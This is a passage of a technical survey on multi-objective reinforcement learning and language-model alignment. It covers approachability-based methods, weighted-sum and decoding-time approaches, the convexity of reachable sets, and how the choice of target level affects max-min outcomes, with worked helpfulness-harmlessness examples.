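Training a new near-optimal policy in every round would be slow. If the developer only wants to reach the target, a policy with a weighted sum of at least zero is enough, which is Blackwell's requirement that the next payoff lie beyond the hyperplane. Miryoosefi and colleagues therefore stop the reinforcement learner once its recent average reward passes a threshold slightly below zero.

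They also keep every trained policy together with its estimated reward vector. When the weights change, they can compute each stored policy's new weighted sum without running the policy again. If one of these sums passes the threshold, they reuse that policy. Otherwise, they start training from the stored policy with the highest sum.

If no policy can reach a non-negative weighted sum, the target cannot be reached. In practice, the developer sees only that long training has not succeeded, which Miryoosefi and colleagues call "empirically infeasible". Training can also fail this way because the reinforcement learner is weak, even if a better one would reach the target.

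### The Mars rover experiments

They tested ApproPO in a small grid world called Mars rover. The agent starts at the top left and must get to the bottom right without hitting a rock. An episode ends when the agent hits a rock, reaches the goal or has taken 300 steps. Each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, and 5% of the time the environment replaces the agent's action with a random one.

The comparison method was reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), published by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor in 2019. RCPO maximises a reward subject to limits on other quantities, and adjusts a weight on each limit, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. It can only handle a separate limit on each quantity. Both methods used the same actor-critic reinforcement learning algorithm, A2C, with the same settings. The learning rate for the weights was tuned separately for each method, and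 results were averaged over 25 runs.

Both methods had to keep the discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. RCPO maximised reward under that limit, while ApproPO had to reach a reward of at least −0.17. ApproPO met the safety limit and reached a similar reward to RCPO after a similar amount of experience, around 8,000 steps, which is far faster than the worst-case bound would suggest. But Miryoosefi and colleagues had set ApproPO's required reward slightly below RCPO's final result, so they had good reason to think it was attainable. A developer without such a result would have to search for the highest attainable reward, for which Miryoosefi and colleagues suggest a binary search that reuses the stored policies.

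A second version of ApproPO also had a diversity constraint, meant to encourage exploration. It required the vector of the agent's visit frequencies to lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.12 of the uniform distribution over the cells in the upper-right triangle, excluding rocks. The experimenters chose 0.12 because ApproPO did not meet this limit when the constraint was not imposed. The constraint defines a ball, which separate limits on the cells cannot express, so RCPO cannot enforce it. The number of weights rose from 2 to 66, but this added little computation, since the policy network has 8,704 parameters and training it takes most of the time.

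With the constraint, ApproPO spread its visits over more of the grid and still reached similar safety and reward. The published visit maps come from a single run, though the curves average over all 25. A mixture suits this requirement because several policies that each follow a fixed route can be diverse on average. The experiment shows that a convex target can express useful requirements beyond a list of levels. It is weaker evidence about large models, where training even one policy per round takes a lot of compute.

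### When the target may be out of reach

ApproPO assumes a working reinforcement learner. In *Provably Efficient Algorithms for Multi-Objective Competitive RL*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2021) instead counted every episode the agent needs to learn about its environment. They measured performance by the distance from the average return over all episodes so far to the target set, so poor results from early exploration count against the agent. In their setting, an opponent may affect both the scores and the next state.

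The setting is tabular, with few enough states and actions to keep a count for each combination. At the start of an episode, the algorithm uses the current direction to combine the objectives into one number and plans a policy from its estimates of how actions change the state. After the episode, it updates those estimates, the average return and the direction. One version computes the direction by projection, as Blackwell did. Another changes the direction gradually, which takes less computation when projecting onto the target set is hard but maximising a weighted sum over it is easy.

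The agent also has to try actions it knows little about. If it always followed its current estimates, it might never retry an action that went badly the first time. The algorithm therefore makes each estimate more favourable by a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. After 100 tries the bonus is a tenth of what it was after one. The counts do not depend on the weights, so experience gathered while pursuing helpfulness remains useful when the direction turns toward harmlessness. Mannor and Shimkin's grid, by contrast, has a separate learner for each direction.

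Without an opponent, and with $d$ objectives, $n_s$ states (at least as many as objectives), $n_a$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the distance after $K$ episodes is, with high probability, at most

$$\delta + \tilde O\!\left(d\,\sqrt{\frac{H^3\, n_s\, n_a}{K}}\right)$$

where the $\tilde O$ notation hides constants and logarithms. Yu and colleagues compare this with a known lower bound and conclude that no algorithm can do much better in its dependence on states, actions, steps and episodes. Whether the dependence on the number of objectives is the best possible remains open.

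The dependence on states rules out a direct application to language models. If a state is the text written so far and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible states after ten tokens. The 2025 language-model algorithm that builds on this work has to obtain its guarantees in another way.

An unreachable target can still be δ-approachable, meaning that the player can approach the set of all points within δ of it. Without an opponent, the smallest such δ is the distance from the target to the nearest reward vector that a mixture can attain. Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm gets this close without knowing δ, using the same updates as for a reachable target. ApproPO's bound has a similar term, but Yu and colleagues also account for opponents and exploration.

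This matters because the people setting the target rarely know the reachable set. A company may ask for helpfulness of at least 8 and harmlessness of at least 6 because those levels suit its product. In the three-response example, no policy meets both requirements, and a distance-minimising method moves toward (6.97, 5.38). The developer gets a usable compromise and some evidence that the target is too demanding.

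The evidence is imperfect because slow learning can look like an unreachable target for a long time. The compromise also divides the shortfall by geometry, which here leaves helpfulness 1.03 short and harmlessness 0.62 short, even if the company regards the harmlessness level as non-negotiable. A developer with one firm requirement and one aspiration should not treat them the same way when measuring distance to the target.

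Reaching the target can also be too modest a goal, since every point inside it counts as equally good. Mannor and Shimkin addressed this with a family of nested targets, where the player tries to approach the smallest one possible. Yu and colleagues minimise a cost function while approaching the target, in the setting without an opponent. Their guarantee for the cost weakens when the boundaries of the reachable set and the target cross at a small angle, because a tiny violation of the target can then reduce the cost a lot. The relevant factor is 2 when the boundaries cross at a right angle and about 20 when they cross at about 6 degrees.

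### The choice of distance

Yu and colleagues use Euclidean distance throughout and leave other distances as an open question. In *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2023) argue that the maximum norm, which measures a vector by its largest entry, is often more useful. Under that norm, a reward vector is within 0.5 of a target set defined by minimum levels exactly when no objective is more than 0.5 below its minimum.

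The choice of distance determines which weights the method may use. Dann and colleagues prove a general version of the shortfall formula. For any measure of the gap between two vectors that meets mild conditions, the distance to a closed convex set equals the largest weighted shortfall over an associated set of weights. For Euclidean distance, the weights are the vectors whose squared entries sum to at most 1. For the maximum norm, they are the vectors whose entries have absolute values that sum to at most 1.

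The weak model at (4, 1) falls 3 and 4 short of the levels 7 and 5. Euclidean distance weights each objective in proportion to its shortfall, which gives (0.6, 0.8). The maximum-norm distance is 4, and it puts all the weight on the largest shortfall, which is harmlessness here, so the weights are (0, 1).

An algorithm that always put all its weight on the objective with the largest shortfall could swing back and forth as the ranking changed. Dann and colleagues describe a steadier version in which an online learner penalises concentrated weights. Each objective's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated shortfall, so objectives that persistently lag end up with most of the weight.

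The two distances also give different compromises when the target is unreachable. For the levels of 8 and 6, the closest point in the maximum norm is (7.125, 5.125), which falls 0.875 short on both objectives. Compared with the Euclidean compromise, this lowers the worst shortfall from 1.03 to 0.875 but raises the shortfall in harmlessness from 0.62 to 0.875. Neither compromise is right in general, but the maximum norm suits a developer who cares about the worst shortfall, provided that one point means about the same thing on every objective. Multiplying the harmlessness scores by ten would change the compromise under both distances.

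The maximum norm also gives a better guarantee when there are many constraints. Dann and colleagues' regret bound grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints, whereas ApproPO's grows with the square root of that number.

Dann and colleagues are mainly concerned with problems that have a very large number of objectives, such as minimizing swap regret. Swap regret compares a player's choices with the result of every rule that assigns each action a replacement, possibly the action itself. With 10 actions there are 10 billion such rules, and each adds an entry to the payoff vector. Dann and colleagues replace this vector with one of only 100 entries and measure distance with a pseudonorm. A pseudonorm is like an ordinary norm, except that it may give a vector and its negative different sizes and may give a non-zero vector size zero. It can therefore measure shortfalls without counting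 surpluses.

### A policy gradient version and its remaining error

The tabular guarantees do not apply when the state is a continuous quantity such as temperature, which can take infinitely many values. *An Online Multiobjective Policy Gradient for Long-run Average-reward Markov Decision Process* (Misra, Bujorianu and Wisniewski, 2025) extends Mannor and Shimkin's method to continuous states and replaces the parallel learners with a single policy. The extended method uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that increases its expected reward.

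The algorithm's outer loop runs each time the system returns to a chosen reference state. It projects the average reward vector onto the target and updates the projection direction. The inner loop then trains the policy on the weighted reward for that direction until the next return. The weights therefore change during one continuous run, without a separate training job for each direction.

Misra and colleagues tried it on a simulated house whose controller must keep both temperature and humidity in a comfortable region. Heating or cooling affects both. The controller has three basic policies, and an opponent picks the worst outcome that each one allows. The long-run average still entered the target region. This is a single toy example, chosen to resemble Mannor and Shimkin's.

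Their convergence argument is less secure than the proofs for ApproPO and the tabular algorithms. It holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long learning takes. They also argue that because gradient steps improve the weighted reward, the policy reaches the best guaranteed value for the current direction. This does not follow in general, since gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum and the inner loop may end before training has converged.

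Even perfect training would find only the best policy that the chosen parameters can represent. If that policy falls short of the weighted sum that Blackwell's rule requires, the gap acts like $\varepsilon_0$ in ApproPO's bound, and further updates of the projection direction may not remove it. Training a neural network by gradient steps can leave the same kind of gap, so the distance from the target set that a developer measures after training may reflect the limits of the learner as well as the difficulty of the target.

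## Weighted sums in language model alignment, 2023 to 2024

In 2023 and 2024, most methods for aligning a language model to several objectives maximised a weighted sum of rewards. Xiong and Singh presented their 2025 approachability method as an alternative, arguing that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one". This is only partly right, since some choice of weights usually does produce such a policy, but the developer doesn't know those weights before training.

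### Training on a weighted reward

The most direct method keeps the KL penalty of ordinary RLHF and replaces the single reward with a weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$, whose weights add up to 1. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in each update. A variant called MODPO uses a loss like DPO's. For two objectives, it treats a model trained for one as an implicit reward model for that objective and learns the other from comparisons.

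Both methods need a new training run for every choice of weights. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a small change in preferences can change the best policy a lot, so a developer who wants to choose the trade-off later has to train on a fine grid of weights. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings of two objectives, 66 of three and 286 of four.

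Rewards-in-context needs only one training run. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*. The developer writes each training response's scores into its prompt and fine-tunes the model on these prompts and responses. Later, the developer converts a user's weights into desired scores and writes those into the prompt instead. With two objectives, a weight of 0.5 or more becomes the highest score, and a weight of 0.3 becomes a score 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest. The prompt therefore specifies a level for each objective, but the model is not guaranteed to reach it.

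Mukherjee and colleagues object that all these methods need weights from someone who may not know which weights to choose. Their method trains several policies together, five by default, and rewards them for covering as much of the Pareto front as possible. A person can then choose among the trained policies.

### Averaging the parameters

Rame and colleagues reduced the training needed to one run per objective. They start from a single fine-tuned model, train a separate copy on each reward, and average the copies' parameters. If $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the copy trained on reward $i$, the averaged model, which they call a rewarded soup, has parameters $\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$, where the coefficients $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. Changing the coefficients requires no training, so the developer can try many averages on test prompts and keep the best. The averaged model is a single network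 that takes no more compute to run than one of the copies.

Averaging the parameters of two good networks may not give a good network, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses: that an averaged network scores at least the average of the copies' scores on every objective, and that the averaged networks cover the whole Pareto front. They prove that both hold approximately if the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters, a reasonable approximation when the copies remain close together.

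They tested the method on LLaMA-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model summarised news articles, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. The soups scored 0.367, and repeated training on weighted rewards scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soups did slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. In both cases, the soups used two training runs and gave a front about as good as the one from many runs.

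These results are not a guarantee. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that, with a KL penalty, sometimes no average of the parameters gives the best policy. They also describe a simple way averaging can fail. An attention layer multiplies two matrices, so reversing the sign of both leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But an equal average of the original and reversed networks has zeros in both matrices. Copies trained briefly from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much, so the example is little evidence of how often soups fail in practice.

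### Multi-objective decoding

Shi and colleagues combine the models' predictions instead of their parameters, in a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). It uses the formula behind DPO, $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$, where $\pi_i$ is the best policy for the single reward $r_i$. Dividing by the reference policy gives $\exp(r_i/\beta) \propto \pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, where the missing constant may depend on the prompt but not on the response. The same formula with the weighted sum as the reward gives the best policy for that sum:

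$$\pi_w \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i\Big) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\prod_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{w_i} \;=\; \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}$$

In the last step, the powers of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel because the weights add up to 1. The derivation also assumes that every policy has the same reference policy and β. A developer who has one trained policy per objective can therefore compute the best policy for any weights without further training or access to the rewards.

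The three-response example, with scores of (9, 2), (6, 7) and (3, 9), shows how the product behaves. With a large β of 3, which keeps the policies from being too one-sided, the response probabilities are:

| Response | Policy for helpfulness | Policy for harmlessness | MOD with equal weights | Random choice between the two policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 67% | 6% | 28% | 36% |
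| Careful answer | 24% | 32% | 39% | 28% |
| Refusal | 9% | 62% | 33% | 36% |

The careful answer is the most likely response under MOD, though not under either trained policy. A product is large only if both factors are reasonably large, so MOD favours responses that are reasonably likely under both policies. Choosing one of the two policies at random makes the careful answer the least likely response.

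The formula applies to complete responses, and nobody can compute it for every possible response. MOD therefore works one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it picks the token with the largest weighted product of probabilities. This can miss the best complete response when the models assign similar probabilities to the next token but very different ones to what follows. Suppose both models give 60% to starting with "Yes" and 40% to starting with "Partly". After "Yes", there are two possible continuations, to which one model gives 99% and 1% and the other gives 1% and 99%. After "Partly", both models give 100% to the same continuation. With equal weights, the best complete response starting with "Yes" has a product of 0.06 and the one starting with "Partly" has 0.4, but MOD picks "Yes" because 60% is more than 40%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that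 working token by token may lower quality.

Real models are also only approximately optimal for their rewards. If each model's log-probabilities are within $L$ of the ideal ones, and its KL divergence from the reference policy (with the expectation taken under the reference policy) is at most $C$, the combined policy's penalised reward is within $2e^{C}L$ of the best possible. With $L = 0.1$, this bound is 0.54 for $C = 1$ and 4.0 for $C = 3$, so the guarantee is useful only if the models stay close to the reference policy.

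Shi and colleagues trained separate LLaMA2-7B models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of parameter averaging. MOD did worse than weighted-reward training at balancing harmlessness with humour. It has to run every model for each token. The models may differ in size but must use the same tokenizer.

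Another experiment combined a coding model with two chat models, one trained for safety and the other for general answer quality. Separately, they scored 41.7, 26.2 and 27.4 on a coding benchmark. The combination scored 22.0 with nearly equal weights, lower than any of the three models, and 45.1 with a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, higher than all of them. A developer who needed a coding score of at least 40 could not have worked out suitable weights from the separate scores.

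### Why the formula needs a weighted sum

If the developer instead gives each response the lower of its two scores, the full answer scores 2, the careful answer 6 and the refusal 3, so the best policy favours the careful answer. Adding 10 to every harmlessness score changes these lower scores to 9, 6 and 3, so the best policy then favours the full answer.

But adding a constant to a reward does not change the best policy for that reward, so the harmlessness policy is the same in both cases. A formula that used only the single-objective policies and the reference policy would therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. A weighted sum avoids this problem because adding the constant does not change its best policy either.

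Xiong and Singh note that MOD's derivation fails in the same way for a family of non-linear combinations. Before 2025, the only method they knew of for this family computed the combined reward for each response and trained a new policy on it. This training takes a lot of compute, and it also optimizes a different objective, since it combines the scores of each response rather than the policy's average scores.

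### Why some weighted sum reaches every Pareto optimal policy

The belief that weighted sums miss balanced policies comes from reinforcement learning. Hayes and colleagues distinguish the Pareto front from the set of policies that some weighted sum would select, because the front can contain policies outside that set. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) report in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that for more than a decade researchers had thought reachable sets were irregularly shaped, which would mean that no weighted sum could reach some parts of the front.

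This belief is wrong for a language model that may randomise freely, because its reachable set is convex when there is no KL penalty. Given two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi''$, a policy that answers each prompt with $\pi'$ with probability $\lambda$ and with $\pi''$ otherwise has average scores equal to the weighted average of the two policies' average scores.

The penalty only helps the mixture, because KL divergence is a convex function of the policy. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two responses, and each trained policy always gives a different one of them. Each has a divergence of 0.69, but an even mixture of the two is identical to the reference policy and has a divergence of 0. Let $S(\pi)$ be the reward vector with the KL penalty subtracted from every entry. Then, in every entry,

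$$S\big(\lambda\pi' + (1-\lambda)\pi''\big) \;\ge\; \lambda\, S(\pi') + (1-\lambda)\, S(\pi'')$$

The mixture may score strictly more than the average, so the average may not be the reward vector of any policy, and the reachable set may not be convex. Adding every vector that lies below a member of the reachable set gives a convex set $D$. Any average of two vectors in $D$ lies below the reward vector of some mixture, so it is also in $D$.

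If a reward vector $v$ is Pareto optimal, no vector in $D$ is higher than $v$ in every entry. The vectors that are higher in every entry form a convex set, so a hyperplane through $v$ separates them from $D$. This gives weights $w$ with $w\cdot z \le w\cdot v$ for every $z$ in $D$. No weight can be negative, because $D$ extends downward without limit in every entry, and a negative weight would make the weighted sum arbitrarily large. So $v$ maximises a weighted sum with non-negative weights. Conversely, maximising a weighted sum whose weights are all positive gives a Pareto optimal vector.

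Lu and colleagues prove convexity for the harder case in which each action affects later states, provided the policy can randomise at every step. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that with finitely many states and actions, the reachable set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners like the triangle in the three-response example.

### An example with a curved boundary

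Real reachable sets have unknown shapes, but a simple curved one makes the choice of weights easier to follow. Let $v_1$ be the average helpfulness and $v_2$ the average harmlessness, on an invented scale and with the KL penalty already subtracted. Suppose that policies can reach exactly the pairs with

$$\frac{v_1^2}{4} + v_2^2 \le 1, \qquad v_1, v_2 \ge 0$$

This is a quarter of an ellipse. The highest reachable helpfulness is 2 and the highest reachable harmlessness is 1. For weights $(w_1, w_2)$, the best reward vector is

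$$v = \frac{(4w_1,\; w_2)}{\sqrt{4w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

and its weighted sum equals the square root in the denominator. Some values are:

| Weights | Best reward vector | Lower entry | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1.79, 0.45) | 0.45 | 1.118 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | (1.60, 0.60) | 0.60 | 1.000 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (1.30, 0.76) | 0.76 | 0.922 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.894, 0.894) | 0.894 | 0.894 |
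| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.43, 0.98) | 0.43 | 0.922 |

Equal weights produce a higher score for helpfulness than for harmlessness, because this model can gain a lot of helpfulness for a small loss of harmlessness. Weighting harmlessness four times as heavily as helpfulness produces (0.894, 0.894), the vector with the highest possible lower entry. A weighted sum can therefore reach the policy that does best on its worst objective, the kind of policy that Xiong and Singh said linear aggregation rules out.

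These weights also give the smallest weighted sum in the table. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in general, the best achievable lowest score equals the smallest value, over all weights, of the maximised weighted sum. One direction of the equality holds because a weighted average of scores is never below the lowest of them. The maximised weighted sum is a convex function of the weights, so a search that gradually adjusts the weights can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

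The weights depend on the slope of the reachable set's boundary, so the developer would have to know that set to calculate them. They also become outdated when the model changes. Suppose better training raises the highest reachable helpfulness from 2 to 3 and leaves the highest harmlessness at 1. With the old weights of (0.2, 0.8), the best reward vector moves from (0.894, 0.894) to (1.8, 0.8). A developer who requires harmlessness of at least 0.85 would now miss that target, even though the model could become more helpful without becoming less harmless. Equal scores now require weights of (0.1, 0.9).

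### Where the argument breaks down

The convexity argument requires policies that can be mixed. Suppose a model must always give the same response to a prompt, and the careful answer now scores (6, 5). The careful answer is still Pareto optimal among the three responses, because the full answer is less harmless and the refusal is less helpful, but no weighted sum selects it. The full answer beats it when the weight on helpfulness is above 0.5, and the refusal beats it when that weight is below 0.57, so at least one of them scores higher at every weight. If the model may randomise, an even mixture of full answers and refusals scores (6, 5.5) and the careful answer is no longer Pareto optimal, though users would never get a careful answer from that mixture.

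MOD always takes the best token, so it also gives a single fixed response per prompt. This matters less over many prompts because the gaps between achievable average scores become small. For example, if 100 prompts each have one response scoring (2, 0) and another scoring (0, 2), a fixed choice for each prompt can produce 101 evenly spaced averages from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

A related problem is that a neural network of fixed size may be unable to reproduce the mixture of two other networks' response probabilities, and training may stop before it finds the best parameters. Rame and colleagues therefore define the Pareto front of a real model relative to a training procedure. The proofs do not establish how large the gaps are for such models. In Rame and colleagues' experiments, the fronts bulged outward beyond the straight line between the two specialised models, and weighted sums work well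 on fronts of this shape. A developer can also restore convexity by deploying a mixture policy.

Flat faces cause a different problem. All mixtures of two answers tie, so training may return any of them, as in the three-response example at a weight of 0.625. Qiu and colleagues give a simpler case with two actions whose reward vectors are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). All mixtures of these actions tie at equal weights.

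Lu and colleagues show that adding a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the policy's entropy, removes the ties. The front becomes strictly curved, each set of positive weights has exactly one best reward vector, and a small change in the weights moves that vector only a little. A KL penalty has a similar effect, and with a uniform reference policy it differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant. But if β is small, the front stays almost flat, which is why so few weights met both requirements in the three-response example. A stronger term makes the weights easier to set but pulls the policy further from the original objectives. When Lu and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot, strengthening the term made training faster and steadier, but the largest value they tried lowered the final reward.

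Qiu and colleagues prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation to the weighted sum. It minimises the largest weighted gap between each objective's score and its best possible value. In their example, equal preferences give the point (0.5, 0.5) on the flat face, and preferences of 0.75 and 0.25 give (0.65, 0.35), so each point on the face corresponds to different preferences. On the ellipse, equal preferences give (1.6, 0.6), which a weighted sum also reaches with weights (0.4, 0.6). Tchebycheff scalarisation therefore gives finer control on flat faces, but a developer who needs a particular level of harmlessness still has to find the preferences that produce it.

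Xiong and Singh's algorithm also maximises a weighted sum in each round, but it finds the weights with the projection rule, so the developer does not need to know them beforehand. Its final mixture policy can reach points on a flat face that no single choice of weights would reliably produce.

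## Target sets for language models and what the target level does

The projection rule finds weights only after someone has defined a target set. Xiong and Singh, whose paper appeared in February 2025 and at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, use a family of target sets with three settings. For $m$ objectives, the target set contains every reward vector $z$ that has no negative entry and satisfies

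$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\, z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \ge c, \qquad p \le 1$$

The left side is the combined score. The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive, add up to 1 and set the importance of each objective. The exponent $p$ controls how much a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. The target level $c$ is the minimum combined score required. Each entry of $z$ is an average score minus the KL penalty.

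### Importance and tolerance for imbalance

With two equally important objectives and $p = 1$, the combined score is the ordinary average, so the reward vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1) both score 1. With $p = 0.5$, (2, 0) scores only 0.5, while (1, 1) still scores 1. At $p = 0$, the score is the limit of the formula, $\prod_i z_i^{\alpha_i}$, and (2, 0) scores 0. It also scores 0 for every negative $p$. So when $p \le 0$, a policy with zero reward on any objective cannot reach any positive target level.

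As $p$ goes to −∞, the combined score approaches the lowest entry. In the limit, the target set contains the vectors that reach at least $c$ on every objective, and it no longer depends on α. A developer who wants a higher level for harmlessness than for helpfulness has to shift or rescale the scores first.

The ellipse example, in which helpfulness can reach 2 and harmlessness can reach 1, shows how much depends on $p$. With equal importance, the reward vectors with the highest combined scores are:

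| p | Combined score | Best reward vector | Highest reachable level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ordinary average | (1.79, 0.45) | 1.118 |
| 0 | geometric mean | (1.41, 0.71) | 1.000 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | (1.24, 0.78) | 0.961 |
| −∞ | lowest entry | (0.894, 0.894) | 0.894 |

A level of 0.95 is reachable in the first three rows but not in the last, so a value of $c$ means little unless $p$ is also given.

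The developer fixes the α values once, as part of the target's definition, whereas the weights that the projection rule produces can change with the policy. If every entry of the projection $z$ is positive, these weights are proportional to $\alpha_i z_i^{\,p-1}$. With $p = 1$, they are proportional to α for every policy, so the method maximises a fixed weighted sum until the policy reaches the target. If two objectives have equal α and one's level at the projection is half the other's, the lower one gets twice the weight with $p = 0$ and four times the weight with $p = -1$.

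### Why p must be at most 1

The projection rule needs a convex target set, and the set is convex whenever $p \le 1$. For $p$ between 0 and 1, the requirement is equivalent to $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^{\,p} \ge c^{\,p}$. Each power $z_i^{\,p}$ is a concave function, meaning its value at a midpoint is at least the average of its values at the two ends. The sum is therefore concave too, so if two vectors meet the requirement, every vector on the line segment between them does as well.

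For negative $p$, raising both sides to the power $p$ reverses the inequality, and the requirement becomes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^{\,p} \le c^{\,p}$. Negative powers are convex, so the sum at the midpoint of two qualifying points is at most the average of the sums at those points, and the midpoint also qualifies. At $p = 0$ the same argument works with logarithms. At $p = -\infty$ the set is an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

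With $p = 2$ and equal importance, (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41) both have a combined score of 1. Their midpoint (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.71, so it lies outside the target set when $c = 1$. An exponent above 1 favours specialising in one objective. Few developers would want that from a chat assistant, so little is lost by excluding such exponents.

### The worst-off group in max-min RLHF

The case $p = -\infty$ had already appeared in language model alignment, where the objectives represented groups of people instead of qualities such as helpfulness. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that ordinary RLHF averages people's preferences by fitting one reward model to everybody's comparisons.

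Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the more positive of two film reviews 90% of the time and don't care about length. The other 20% prefer the more concise review 90% of the time and don't care about tone. When two reviews differ only in length, the pooled preference for the concise one is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score gap of 0.32, compared with 2.2 for the minority alone. When the reviews differ only in tone, the pooled gap is 1.5. A policy trained on the pooled reward therefore has nearly five times as much to gain from positive tone as from brevity.

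Chakraborty and colleagues found this pattern with GPT-2 and a film review dataset. The majority group strongly preferred positive reviews, and the minority group concise ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. They also proved a lower bound on how far the single reward model must be from a group's own reward model. The bound grows with how distinctive the group's preferences are and is proportional to the share of people outside the group. So if two groups are equally distinctive, the bound for a group with 10% of the people is 2.25 times the bound for a group with 60%.

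Their remedy has two parts. An expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between inferring who belongs to which group and refitting the groups' reward models, replaces the single reward with several. Training then maximises the lowest group score:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

where $u$ runs over the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues present their theorem as an impossibility result for single-reward training, but some of the gap it describes is unavoidable. It compares the single-reward policy with a policy trained for one group alone. Where groups really disagree, no shared policy can match every group's own best, and the max-min policy can't either. Max-min training does change which group gives up the most.

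This objective has no target level. Xiong and Singh's version has a target level $c$, and with $p = -\infty$ their method finds the max-min policy only if the developer picks the right $c$.

### What happens at different levels

In the ellipse example, with $p = -\infty$ and Euclidean distance, the reachable vectors nearest to the target are:

| Target level c | Nearest reward vector | Lower entry | Weights that select it |
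| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | several qualify, including (1.79, 0.45) | 0.45 | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 0.894 | (0.894, 0.894) | 0.894 | (0.20, 0.80) |
| 0.95 | (0.93, 0.88) | 0.88 | (0.21, 0.79) |
| 1.2 | (1.08, 0.84) | 0.84 | (0.24, 0.76) |
| 2 | (1.39, 0.72) | 0.72 | (0.32, 0.68) |
| 10 | (1.73, 0.50) | 0.50 | (0.47, 0.53) |

At $c = 0.4$ the equal-weights policy already meets the target. Its distance to the target is zero, so the method has no projection direction along which to improve it, even though its harmlessness of 0.45 could be twice as high. At $c = 0.894$ the method has to find the balanced point, because no other point meets the target.

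No policy meets the target level $c = 1.2$ on both objectives. The nearest reachable vector falls 0.12 short on helpfulness and 0.36 short on harmlessness. Its harmlessness is therefore 0.84, although a policy exists that scores at least 0.894 on both objectives. A developer who raised the level from 0.894 to 1.2 to make the model more harmless would actually reduce its harmlessness.

This happens because the distance to the target depends on the sum of the squared shortfalls, so when both objectives are short of the target, a gain on either one reduces the distance. In this example, the model can gain a lot of helpfulness by giving up a little harmlessness. At $c = 10$, both shortfalls are between 8 and 10 points, so the projection direction is close to equal weights. As $c$ keeps growing, the result moves back toward (1.79, 0.45), which is what an equally weighted sum gives without a target.

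The effect depends on the choice of distance. Under the maximum norm that Dann and colleagues favour, the distance to this target is $c$ minus the lowest entry, so the nearest vector is (0.894, 0.894) for every unreachable level. Setting $c$ too high would then do no harm. The Euclidean projection rule doesn't have this property.

Xiong and Singh prove a limit on the damage. Let $c^*$ be the highest level that some policy reaches on every objective at once, 0.894 in the example. If the developer uses the level $c$ instead, the worst objective of the policy nearest to the target is below $c^*$ by at most

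$$(\sqrt{m}+1)\,|c^*-c|$$

The max-min policy falls below $c$ by at most $|c^*-c|$ on each of the $m$ objectives, so its distance to the target set is at most $\sqrt m\,|c^*-c|$. The policy nearest the target set is no further away, so none of its entries is more than $\sqrt m\,|c^*-c|$ below $c$. The level $c$ in turn differs from $c^*$ by $|c^*-c|$.

At $c = 1.2$ the theorem bounds the loss at 0.74, while the actual loss is 0.05. Most of the slack comes from the last step, which counts the gap between $c$ and $c^*$ as a loss whether $c$ is too high or too low. When $c$ is too high, the gap benefits the developer, and the same argument gives a bound of $(\sqrt m - 1)(c - c^*)$, or 0.13 here. When $c$ is too low, the target is reachable and the loss is at most $c^* - c$.

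If a developer wants the worst objective's score to be as high as possible, these bounds support aiming slightly high when there are two or three objectives. In the example, setting the level 0.06 above $c^*$ lowers that score by 0.01, while setting it 0.06 below can lower the score by the full 0.06. With nine objectives, the guarantee is only that the score falls by at most 2 points for each point the level is too high, so the case for aiming high is weaker.

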